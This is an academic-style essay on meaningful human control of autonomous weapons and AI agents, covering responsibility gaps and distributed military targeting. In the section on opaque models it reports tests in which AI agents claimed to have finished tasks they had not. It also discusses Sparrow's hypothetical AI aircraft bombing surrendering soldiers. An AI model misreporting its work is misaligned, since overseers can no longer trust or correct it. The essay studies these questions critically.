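Meaningful human control does not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and the commander understands what it will do. Flemisch and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they do not consider a drug dealer's control of an attack dog meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's usage is better for assigning blame, because a commander accused of a war crime should not be able to plead a lack of meaningful control. But under this usage, a treaty that required only meaningful human control would permit the attack, so other laws would have to forbid it.

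The reasons that a system tracks may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers rather than to its operator. If a legislature requires drones to have software that prevents them from firing near hospitals, a drone that does not fire there is responding to human reasons even if its pilot wants to attack.

More machine autonomy can therefore go with more human control. Suppose new software lets a drone recognise ambulances and call off attacks on them without asking anyone. The drone now does more on its own, and it also responds to more of the reasons that matter to people. Changing the surroundings can help too. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control on roads that keep cyclists away from it. (Other writers have since worked out the theory for cars, derived four design properties from it and joined it to an account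 of military planning.)

None of this means that people control any particular weapon. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that robots could not yet reliably tell civilians from people who only appeared to be taking part in armed resistance. They concluded that a robot that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

### Reasons close to the action and far from it

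Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later developed the tracking condition and ordered reasons by their distance from the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are close to the behaviour in time and narrow in content, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and general, such as a plan to get home safely, a commitment that comes with a job, or a social norm. The same behaviour can have reasons at several distances. A drone may turn left because its pilot wants to avoid a hill, because the commander plans to destroy a radar, and because a government wants to win a war.

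A machine can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still miss the distal ones. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group considers mentoring an important part of her job, so she would reject this pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal. She could not have found the problem by checking the agent's actions one at a time.

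*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) also discusses a simple policy that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched for conflicts between reasons. The system responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that pass, it responds to the most proximal. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her until it detects an obstruction that she is not slowing down for. Her intention to keep going conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car takes over.

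The policy suits Lucy, but more distal reasons are not always better. A general's plan to finish a campaign quickly is more distal than a pilot's intention to spare the child on the screen. A drone that followed the two rules would act on the general's plan unless a still more distal reason, such as a law, protected the child. Ordering reasons by distance is a good way to identify whose reasons might bear on a system, but it does not show which of them matter most.

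### Whose reasons, and in which sense

The word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what a person acts on, and a normative reason is something that really counts in favour of acting. A commander who believes that a truck is carrying missiles has a motivating reason to attack it, but no normative reason if the truck is carrying flour.

Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that meaningful human control requires systems to track normative reasons, although writers on the subject had often discussed intentions and plans instead. His argument draws on the concept of guidance control, which requires more than acting on one's motives. An addict who takes a drug acts on a motive but lacks guidance control because the addiction prevents any response to the good reasons for stopping.

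Veluwenkamp's reading of Fischer and Ravizza is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conclusion about the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. The weapon serves the commander's motives but does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack. On this reading, it therefore fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control, even though the commander is plainly to blame.

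Kozlovski objects that machines that tracked only normative reasons would sometimes be too intrusive. A gambling addict might tell an automated car to drive to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Refusing would seem sensible, though, if the passenger wanted to run over a neighbour's flower bed. Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for people's choices is itself a normative reason, and usually strong enough that a car should let its passenger choose the destination. That seems right, but designers would then have to decide when it is strong enough. Kozlovski considers a proposal to set moral boundaries in advance, so that a car would stay off lawns except in an emergency and would never evaluate its passengers' reasons for travelling. Somebody still has to choose those boundaries, and reasonable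 people will disagree about them.

Veluwenkamp also raised a problem for the normative reading. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On this view, if a strike would kill children, the pilot, the programmer and the planner all have the same reason to prevent it. A system that responds to that reason is responding equally to all three people's reasons, so tracking cannot show who is responsible for what the system does.

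Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles connect them to particular reasons. The head of the research group has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to mentor her students as their supervisor. An agent that follows the priorities she sets on this basis is tracking her reasons, even if confidentiality ultimately matters to everyone. They accept that this restricts the theory to cases where somebody has such a role. The reply works well for an assistant with one employer but less well for a weapon, because sparing children is part of the pilot's, the planner's and the programmer's role alike.

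Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the idea that tracking identifies the responsible person. On this view, a system must respond to the right reasons, no matter whose they are, and tracing alone determines who is responsible. This is simpler, and it also handles the unlawful attack, because we can trace the attack to the commander and blame them for it even though the weapon fails the tracking condition.

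### When reasons do not settle the choice

Sometimes the reasons do not favour any one option, even when people know all the reasons. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for many people it would not.

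A commanding officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages may have to choose between negotiating with them and punishing them. Each option has something in its favour, and there is no unit for comparing justice with deterrence. A program could score both and calculate the "best" response, but its designers would have invented the scores.

Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for the tracking condition do not solve this problem. The reasons that fail to settle a choice are often normative ones, and several options may lie within a system's moral boundaries. Kozlovski also criticises Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ordering, arguing that giving each reason a "proximity value" would require a common unit that may not exist. This criticism is only partly fair, because the ordering ranks reasons by their distance from the action, not their importance, and one can often tell which of two reasons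 is more remote without measuring the value of either. But justice and deterrence may be equally remote, in which case the ordering does not help the officer.

The tracking condition can survive this objection because Nozick's test concerns what a system would do if the reasons were different, and does not require a single right answer. A program that recommends negotiating with the mutineers can pass if it would recommend something else on learning that they had killed a hostage. The more serious difficulty is that somebody or something still has to choose among the acceptable options, and a machine may choose the same way thousands of times. If two patients have different but comparable claims to a donated organ, and a program always prefers the younger one, the hospital has a policy on age, perhaps without anyone having decided on it.

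Underdetermination also makes it harder to answer for a decision. A doctor who follows the program's recommendation cannot justify her choice merely by saying that the chosen patient is younger, because other facts favoured the other patient. She needs to know how the program weighed age against those facts.

One solution is for systems to make no recommendation when the reasons do not settle the matter, but Kozlovski points out that this could make them much less useful if such cases are common. Another is the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that a person can create a new reason for choosing an option by committing to it. Kozlovski leaves it to future research whether this could work in systems that include machines. Baum and colleagues make the more practical suggestion that people regularly inspect the cases in which their instructions did not settle what an agent should do, work out what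 they would have preferred, and revise the instructions. That replaces the machine's choice with a human policy, but only for later cases. This may be good enough for a neglected student, who can still get a meeting next week, but not for a patient who has died waiting for an organ.

### How much reliability is enough

No sensor or program is right every time, so the tracking condition has to allow some errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more reliably to signs of distress than one in a shop. They do not explain how to set the threshold.

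In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) propose that the control required should depend on how much risk is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) say that an agent has a "control gap" if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should "have or emulate", which happens exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if nothing goes wrong, while a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes may not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we might forgive some flaws as part of being human but not forgive similar ones in a machine. A driverless car that is slightly safer than the average driver might therefore still not be safe enough.

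This standard explains why the threshold should vary, but it does not give a number. The acceptable error rate also depends on how often people use the system. If a program gets one in a thousand targeting recommendations wrong, an army that uses it 100 times will probably see no errors, while one that uses it 100,000 times can expect about 100.

A system can also pose little risk without tracking human reasons. A drone that never fires creates no risk of a wrongful strike, but it does not respond to anyone's reasons for firing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow for this by treating meaningful human control as only one of four ways to close a control gap. The others are to turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, to add safety barriers, and to restrict where and how people may use it. An error rate measured in a test applies only to similar conditions, as the classifier that relied on snow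 shows. Regulators therefore need evidence about what a system responds to, as well as how often it is wrong.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that if there is a reason to blame somebody for a harm, it must be possible to blame somebody. So either the harm was nobody's fault, or the blame belongs indirectly to people such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed the control gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had earlier rejected "deflationism", their name for the view that the gap is a false problem, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Veluwenkamp has since proposed splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments" in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025). The case of the programmers and commanders who misunderstand the drone looks much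 the same on either view, in that somebody should have made sure the commanders knew about the buses.

### Whether anyone understands an opaque model

Tracing requires a person who is at least in a position to understand what the system can do. Many current AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and even their developers often cannot explain a particular output, so it is doubtful whether anyone is in that position.

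*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the tracking and tracing conditions to scientific research and takes the strict view that tracing fails if people cannot understand how a system's behaviour unfolds. A case discussed by Kozlovski seems to support this view. A program advises Herbert, a human resources executive, to reject a job applicant, April. The program is biased against Black women, but it has official accreditation and Herbert cannot see its reasons. If he follows the advice, he is not to blame for the discrimination, he cannot explain it, and it does not reflect his values.

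Having the program give reasons for its recommendations may not help much. If a recommendation depends slightly on each of a thousand variables, a short list of reasons will be misleading. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, but Kozlovski cites a warning by Barez and colleagues (2025) that such reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Kozlovski also quotes Santoni de Sio (2024), who wrote that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with responsibility gaps.

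Santoni de Sio's view fits the original tracing condition, which concerns a system's capabilities and possible effects and does not mention its inner workings. Doctors could responsibly prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked because they knew a good deal about its effects. Similarly, the company that made Herbert's program could have found the bias without understanding the model, by submitting the same application under different names. Since the condition requires only one suitable person, somebody at that company might meet it even though Herbert does not.

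But testing gives people this kind of understanding only if they vary the right things. Nobody would test a wolf classifier on grass without first suspecting that the background mattered. The problem is greater for AI agents, which can do many things in many settings. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every action of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. They would hold the head of the research group answerable for whether her instructions and inspections were adequate for her role and the risks. She would have to justify them even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

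This makes somebody answerable for the agent, but that person can inspect its work only if its records are accurate. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not, and conclude that people should not use a high-risk agent until they can properly inspect and correct it. The tracing condition supports the same conclusion, because a system is not under meaningful human control if nobody is in a position to understand what it might do, however well it has performed so far.

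## Human control spread over design, planning and organisation

In a modern air force, it is hard to say who would meet the tracing condition, because many people work on a strike before the pilot takes off. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, talked to more than 50 practitioners and observed exercises and war games to find out how they divide the work. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog adapted from an article published in 2019, she describes a routine air strike and argues that debates about human control focus too much on the operator.

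### A routine air strike

An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to given coordinates by satellite. Planners chose the compound in advance. The pilot's briefing package describes the compound and gives its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons, the points to aim at and a weather forecast, which is for a cloudy night with heavy rain. The risk to civilians is low as long as the pilot takes the precautions the planners set.

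The pilot then goes through the six stages of the kill chain:

| Stage | What the pilot does | What the pilot relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound | Coordinates programmed in advance |
| Fix | Usually cannot confirm the target by sight | The aircraft's systems and the planners' checks |
| Track | Keeps flying, since a compound does not move | The same coordinates |
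| Target | Loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact | Approval by intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander |
| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer that suggests when to press it, and the bomb's own guidance |
| Assess | Reports what little is visible | Other people, who may have to collect more evidence |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. When the risk to civilians is low, commanders often let a pilot in this position strike without asking for approval in flight. The pilot has to trust that the planners checked the target properly, that the computer has the timing right and that the bomb will go where it should.

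The pilot seems to lack substantive control by Roff and Moyes's standard, which excludes pressing a button merely because a computer indicates it. Ekelhof also gives the opposite argument, that the pilot releases a particular weapon at a known target expecting a particular effect, so with a good enough briefing this could be an informed decision. But she thinks it may be a mistake to ask about the pilot at all. Other people set the objective, approved the target, estimated the harm to civilians, weighed it against the military advantage and chose the weapon. Some approved the target before anyone had considered which weapon to use. She calls this distributed control, and finds no single "ultimate decision" in it. In another article from the same year, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, she argues that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces actually select and attack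 targets.

The compound illustrates her view well. A legal adviser in an office has documents, colleagues and time that a pilot in a rain cloud lacks, so the adviser is better placed to judge whether the compound is a lawful target. But the planners know only what is in their latest intelligence. If a family moved into the compound after the planners approved it, the pilot could not see them, and perhaps nobody else was looking. The organisation had good control over which building the bombs hit, but much less over who was inside.

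Many strikes also involve less planning than this one. In dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear at short notice, a pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol and when. Somebody sends target details during the flight, and the pilot may not learn what type of target it is or why it matters. Several people still share control, but they have less time to check one another's work.

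### Umbrello's two levels

Umbrello uses systems theory to combine Ekelhof's account with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. He treats an autonomous weapon as one part of a system that also includes the people who design it, plan its missions and deploy it, so a change to any part can alter the behaviour of the whole.

We can describe this system at two levels of abstraction. At the operational level, military planners choose targets, estimate harm, and set the rules of engagement and the limits of the mission. The design level covers how engineers build the weapon, and Umbrello applies the tracking and tracing conditions at this level. He holds that meaningful human control requires both levels.

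Designers must make the weapon respond to the aims and rules that planners set, and the design determines which missions planners can responsibly give it. A designer who does not know how planners estimate civilian harm can hardly build a drone that stays within their estimates. Umbrello therefore wants planners to join design teams, and engineers to consider a weapon's whole life, from the first specification to its use in the field.

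He concludes that even "full" autonomy, by which he means the last of Sharkey's five levels, is not a problem in itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Military planning limits what every soldier, pilot and weapon may do, so none of them is fully autonomous in the sense of determining its own ends.
2. In a planned air strike, the organisation makes the important decisions, and the pilot's part is too small to count as meaningful control.
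3. An autonomous weapon on the same mission would work within the same plan, so the organisation would keep its control.
4. Designers can make the weapon respond to the reasons of planners and commanders, and can ensure that somebody understands it and their own responsibility for it.
5. If people have control at both levels, investigators can trace any wrongful killing to somebody in planning, design or use, so there is no responsibility gap.
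6. The main objection to full autonomy is that it creates such a gap.
7. Therefore, full autonomy is unproblematic when people have control at both levels.

Umbrello does not recommend building fully autonomous weapons. He illustrates his argument with a weapon that kills civilians. If the deaths stay within an estimate that planners lawfully accepted, they trace back to the briefing. If the weapon kills far more, investigators should find out whether its designers made it as responsive as possible to the intentions of the people who planned and used it. Umbrello then writes that if the designers did not, the weapon "was under MHC" (meaningful human control). This is evidently a misprint for "was not", since he goes on to call the weapon unfit for selection and its deployment unlawful.

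### Testing the argument

No soldier or weapon is fully autonomous in Umbrello's sense (premise 1), but this does not answer the critics. Human Rights Watch objects to weapons that select and attack targets without effective human supervision, whether or not those weapons determine their own ends. A soldier, too, can shoot prisoners during an operation that somebody else planned.

The claim about the pilot (premise 2) is more plausible on a cloudy night than on a clear day, when the pilot might notice a school bus at the gate and hold fire. If the pilot does lack meaningful control, the organisation's control may be enough, or air forces may already carry out strikes without enough human control, a practice that autonomous weapons would continue. The comparison shows only that the two kinds of strike are alike, so Umbrello needs a separate reason to think that the organisation's control is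 sufficient. The planners' time, information and legal advice provide one when the target is a compound, but a much weaker one when the target is a truck that may be carrying different people an hour later.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an autonomous weapon would work within the same plan (premise 3). In the F-16 strike, people chose the compound. A machine could replace the pilot and deliver the bombs to the same coordinates without choosing any target, and few critics worry about that. But a weapon that searches a district for vehicles matching a profile takes over part of the planners' job of deciding whether a particular object is a lawful target. The F-16 case is therefore a fair argument for replacing the pilot but not the people who checked the compound.

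Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, draws on similar military doctrine but concludes more cautiously that weapons performing targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations. The state must follow steps like NATO's, and people must still decide when and how to use the weapon given the conditions at the time.

Lucy Suchman gives a reason to doubt that designers can make a weapon respond to all the relevant reasons (premise 4). In *Il/legal War* (2025), her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's book, she repeats an argument she made to a UN meeting in 2016. The law requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, but it has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition program. A 1977 treaty essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Legal rules and military orders are vague because they rely on people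 to judge how they apply in situations nobody could specify beforehand.

This argument is weaker now than it was in 2016, because trained models can follow loosely worded instructions and interpret unfamiliar scenes without a precise rule for each case. But Suchman also uses a distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas that still matters. Engineers may be able to verify that a program meets its specification, but this does not show that the specification suits the situation where people use the program. To find that out, they need repeated trials in conditions very like those of real use, and an army cannot rehearse a real war in this way. Even if designers built a weapon that responded to the right reasons, the army might have too little evidence to know it.

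Tracing a wrongful killing to somebody (premise 5) is also harder than Umbrello suggests. He does not explain what follows if investigators find that the designers did everything they could and the weapon still killed far too many people. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, points out that complex technical systems suffer "normal accidents", occasional failures that nobody can predict or design out. Investigators could trace such a failure to the people who accepted the risk, but those people may have had good reasons to accept it.

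It is also unclear who must understand the weapon. Umbrello treats the military as a "supraindividual agent" that can have control, and includes the military institution and even the state among those who may understand a weapon that its user does not. The tracing condition, however, requires a human being. Suppose staff in one office know that children attend classes in the compound on Saturdays, and another office moves the strike from Friday to Saturday. In a sense the air force knows enough to prevent the deaths, but no member of it does. The condition may be satisfied if the air force counts as the one who understands, but not if a person must understand. Umbrello could solve this by requiring a named officer to combine the information from both levels before each mission, but then that officer's time and competence would limit what the military could do.

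Umbrello acknowledges that critics have objections to full autonomy besides the main one in premise 6, such as the dehumanisation of war and the harm to human dignity. His argument does not answer these. At most it shows that full autonomy need not create a responsibility gap if the weapon responds to the right reasons and a competent person can answer for it. Such a weapon would already satisfy many people who worry about control, but they doubt that armies can build one and know that they have done so.

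Umbrello concedes that his account has more difficulty with fast-changing combat, especially on the ground. A ground robot may meet situations that the planners did not foresee, so operational control may not be enough and more would depend on design. He suggests that regulators should treat air, ground and naval weapons differently, but how much the planners have settled before the attack matters more. They could leave as much undecided for an aircraft looking for unexpected targets as for a ground robot, and would leave very little undecided if they ordered a ground robot to demolish one empty bunker.

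### How wide the system should be

If the operator is too narrow a focus, we need a way to decide how far to widen it. Flemisch and colleagues base their model on the bow-tie diagram, which the chemical industry developed to study accidents. The critical event goes in the middle, with what leads up to it on the left and how people respond to its consequences on the right. For the F-16 strike, the release of the bombs would be in the middle, the approval of the target and the pilot's training on the left, and the damage assessment and any investigation on the right.

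The right-hand side usefully adds to Umbrello's account, which focuses much less on what happens after an attack. If the pilot can confirm only that the bombs hit the compound, the planners may never learn that their estimate of civilian harm was wrong, and they could repeat the mistake in the next strike.

Flemisch and colleagues place this diagram inside larger and larger layers: combinations of systems, organisations, societies and finally the Earth. Their rule is to widen the scope until analysts expect no substantial effects beyond it. Automated trading and modern weapons can have effects around the world, so the layers extend to the whole planet, with an added box for space. This may help an analyst look for overlooked causes, but a court cannot use it to decide whom to prosecute.

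They more helpfully define control as influence strong enough to keep a situation as the controller prefers it, or to move it that way. A taxpayer who helped pay for the F-16 influences the strike a little but does not control it. Without such a threshold, each widening of the boundary would add more supposed controllers who had too little influence to direct the outcome.

For political reasons, Suchman wants to extend meaningful human control from the use of weapons to the decision to go to war, and to include "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted". Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before a vote on the war. She hoped the leak would stop the invasion, but the invasion went ahead despite enormous demonstrations. Prosecutors charged her under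 the Official Secrets Act, but dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to challenge the legality of the war in court.

Suchman is right that Umbrello's operational level takes a war's aims as given, so it would not reveal the problem if a planner and a pilot did everything right in a war that should never have started. Democratic control of war does not replace control of weapons, however, because voters can support a lawful war in which a drone's targeting software kills the wrong people. They can also stop a war without knowing anything about that software. The laws of war bind soldiers on both sides, whichever side started the war. It is clearer to treat democratic control of war and control of weapons as separate requirements than to call both "meaningful human control".

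Williams argues that the word "human" needs as much attention as "control". In his view, the debate about autonomous weapons assumes an idealised person who is Western, rational, white and male, usually a strategist, lawyer or officer. The people most likely to live under these weapons, such as those in places where the United States has used armed drones, have almost no part in that debate. He found no interest in asking them which tasks they would allow the weapons to perform, or how they would balance control against military advantage. He wants researchers to ask these questions but does not predict the answers.

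Williams acknowledges that non-Western governments have taken part in the UN talks, but he finds that they mostly argue in the same legal and strategic terms. The criticism also applies to Ekelhof's and Umbrello's accounts. In both, many people share control, but nearly all of them work for the attacking side or its suppliers. An army cannot give its enemies a vote on its targets, but it could ask people who have lived through earlier strikes what its planners got wrong, for example about when families use a building. This would give planners better information, but it would not give the people consulted any control.

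### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

Spreading control across an organisation might make more people responsible or leave nobody responsible. The best-known arguments for such a responsibility gap concern the machine more than the organisation. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it if it was burning normally, but the manufacturer if it exploded. An operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to user by specifying what the machine will do.

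Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground are easy to cross and then chooses its own route. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the program was sound and the rover acted on experience gathered on Mars. Some machines learn by trial and error while people are using them, so errors are part of how they work and not simply product faults. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control to be responsible. He thinks giving these machines up is unrealistic, so he expects society to face this gap in responsibility.

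The argument shows that nobody may be to blame for a particular error, but people can still be to blame for taking the risk. Matthias admits in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without adequate warnings, but sets this aside as a different point, though it is central for weapons. By the reasoning behind the tracing condition, a commander who sends out a drone knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack is responsible for that decision. This leaves a smaller gap, for harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen even as a risk.

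Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It understands the facts and acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would face war crimes charges. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes a passage arguing that the more autonomous such a machine is, the less we can properly blame its designers or the officer who sent it. We cannot hold the machine responsible because we cannot punish it. If we insisted on blaming the officer, we would sometimes blame someone entirely for actions they had no control over.

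Sparrow adds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible.

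His argument depends on a strong kind of autonomy, in which the machine acts on its own ends. He accepts that weapons that only steer themselves to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A drone that attacks whatever matches a stored profile is much closer to these weapons than to the aircraft in his story. The argument is stronger against a system that forms its own plans in ways its makers cannot predict, although a person still chose to arm that system.

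Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already offers a way to determine who is responsible for an autonomous robot's actions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The chain of command works well for assigning responsibility when one person had both the knowledge and the power to prevent a death, but less well when the knowledge was divided among several people.

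### Many hands and the nearest person

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result, even if no machine is involved. Several people have some control and each can reasonably claim to have relied on the others, whereas in the cases Matthias describes, nobody has enough control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that explaining what went wrong gets harder as the system becomes more complex.

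In May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs (JDAMs) on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had used a flawed method to locate the building, that the databases for checking targets did not contain the embassy's correct location, and that the reviewers had caught neither mistake. The bombs worked, and the crew hit the coordinates they had been given. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

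This was distributed control of the kind that Ekelhof describes, and adding more reviewers would not have helped if they had all used the same databases. The agency explained the error and disciplined some of its staff, so the responsibility gap was not complete. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (roughly, people's duty to prevent harm). An organisation can close one without closing another. Tenet's testimony provided some public accountability, but people can still doubt whether the dismissed officer was the most culpable.

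Organisations can also put too much blame on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls somebody in this position a "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light led the operators to think it had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators, though they had not designed the misleading light. (Some people see the prosecution of the safety driver after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in the same way.)

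The F-16 pilot is an obvious candidate for this role. If the compound turned out to be a school, the public would want to know who dropped the bombs, and the pilot had pressed the switch. A rule that only requires a person to approve each attack could make this worse, because that person could be blamed for the attack without having had the means to judge it.

Spreading control does not have to dilute responsibility, because one person's blame does not lessen another's. If two planners both know that a compound is a school and both approve the strike, each is fully to blame. People escape blame when they could not have known about the danger or could not have done anything about it. To share control without losing responsibility, an army therefore has to give each person the information and authority their part requires. It also has to make somebody answerable for how the parts fit together,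 including whether a second check uses different evidence from the first.

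## When a weapon must be controlled: at each attack, by prior limits, or through command

An army can give its planners, engineers and pilots the right information and authority without specifying when they must use them. With some weapons, people exercise all their control before launch. Scholars disagree about whether that can be enough, and their answers are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

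Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars inside an area of 100 square kilometres. The munition circles for up to two hours, compares any radar signal it detects with a stored list of military types, and dives onto the first match. Unlike the radar-hunting drone in earlier examples, it does not wait for a pilot's approval, and nobody can contact it after launch. (Israel's Harpy NG works similarly and can search for up to nine hours.) At launch, all the radars the planners know about are in open fields. Ninety minutes later, an enemy crew parks a radar in a schoolyard and switches it on, and the munition can detect the radar but not the school.

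### A human decision close to each attack

On the strictest view, a person must make a judgement about this particular radar shortly before the munition dives. The philosopher Peter Asaro defends this view on grounds of human dignity. According to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), he thinks the laws of war already require human judgement in every decision to use lethal force, although nobody needed to say so while people made all the decisions. In a passage quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), he adds that the person who verifies the target and starts the attack must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable.

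This rules out the munition as described. The army could use it if it had a radio link and a camera, and if the operator had enough time to notice the school. The requirement would still apply in an otherwise empty desert, because the radar's crew have dignity too. It is much harder to defend on these grounds if the radar has no crew and nobody is nearby.

Roff and Moyes argue from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that gives the duty to protect civilians to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that people must take precautions for each attack separately, at the tactical level, so a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough. Their practical reason is that a commander can predict less when a weapon searches a larger area, for longer, or in more complicated surroundings.

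The length of the search can matter a lot. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 1% chance that somebody moves a radar next to a school. The chance that this happens is about 11% during a two-hour search and 42% during a nine-hour one, even though the weapon and the area are the same.

The boundary between one attack and the next is less clear. Roff and Moyes admit that the law sets no fixed limits on an attack's area or duration. If the whole two-hour search is a single attack, the commander who launched the munition did make a decision about that attack. Roff and Moyes worry that armies with more capable machines may start to call ever larger operations "an attack", until one judgement covers a whole province for a week. They want a requirement of human control to prevent this, but they do not say how long an attack may last or how large an area it may cover.

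They also list more general elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", so a program that called off the dive when it detected a school might count as intervention.

Horowitz and Scharre propose three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, people have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively. These components don't specify how soon before the strike operators must decide. Horowitz and Scharre think that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far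 away to see has meaningful control, even though all the pilot's information comes from sensors and computers. The commander could therefore meet their standard before launch, but only with good reason to think that the information about the radars would stay accurate for two hours.

In the Modern War Institute article, Lena Trabucco objects that requiring a person to authorise each attack secures meaningful control but cancels the advantage of autonomy. If the army chose this munition because the enemy jams radio links, compulsory approval would let the enemy protect every radar by jamming. Supporters of the requirement can accept this disadvantage, as they accept the drawbacks of other precautions. Armed forces sometimes accept it too. Britain's Brimstone missile could at first only search for its own targets, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal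 Air Force asked for a modification that let people select the target with a laser. The disadvantage would be greater against an enemy with good jammers, but that does not show that a decision made two hours earlier is as good as one made at the time of the attack.

### Limits set before launch

Wood calls the strict requirement a "ban in disguise". If meaningful human control is mandatory and means that a person takes part in each attack, armies may never use a weapon off the loop, however well it works. The definition thus prohibits these weapons before anyone has shown that they do more harm. It also excludes many anti-missile systems. Horowitz and Scharre similarly argue in Just Security that a definition misses what is new about autonomy if it rules out weapons that armies have used for decades without controversy.

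Wood's charge of disguise is only partly fair. Human Rights Watch, one of its targets, states openly that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants. The requirement also leaves the army free to use the same munition with a radio link. But Wood is right that no design for a weapon off the loop could meet the requirement, so the charge is fair against anyone who presents it as a standard that engineers could meet for such weapons.

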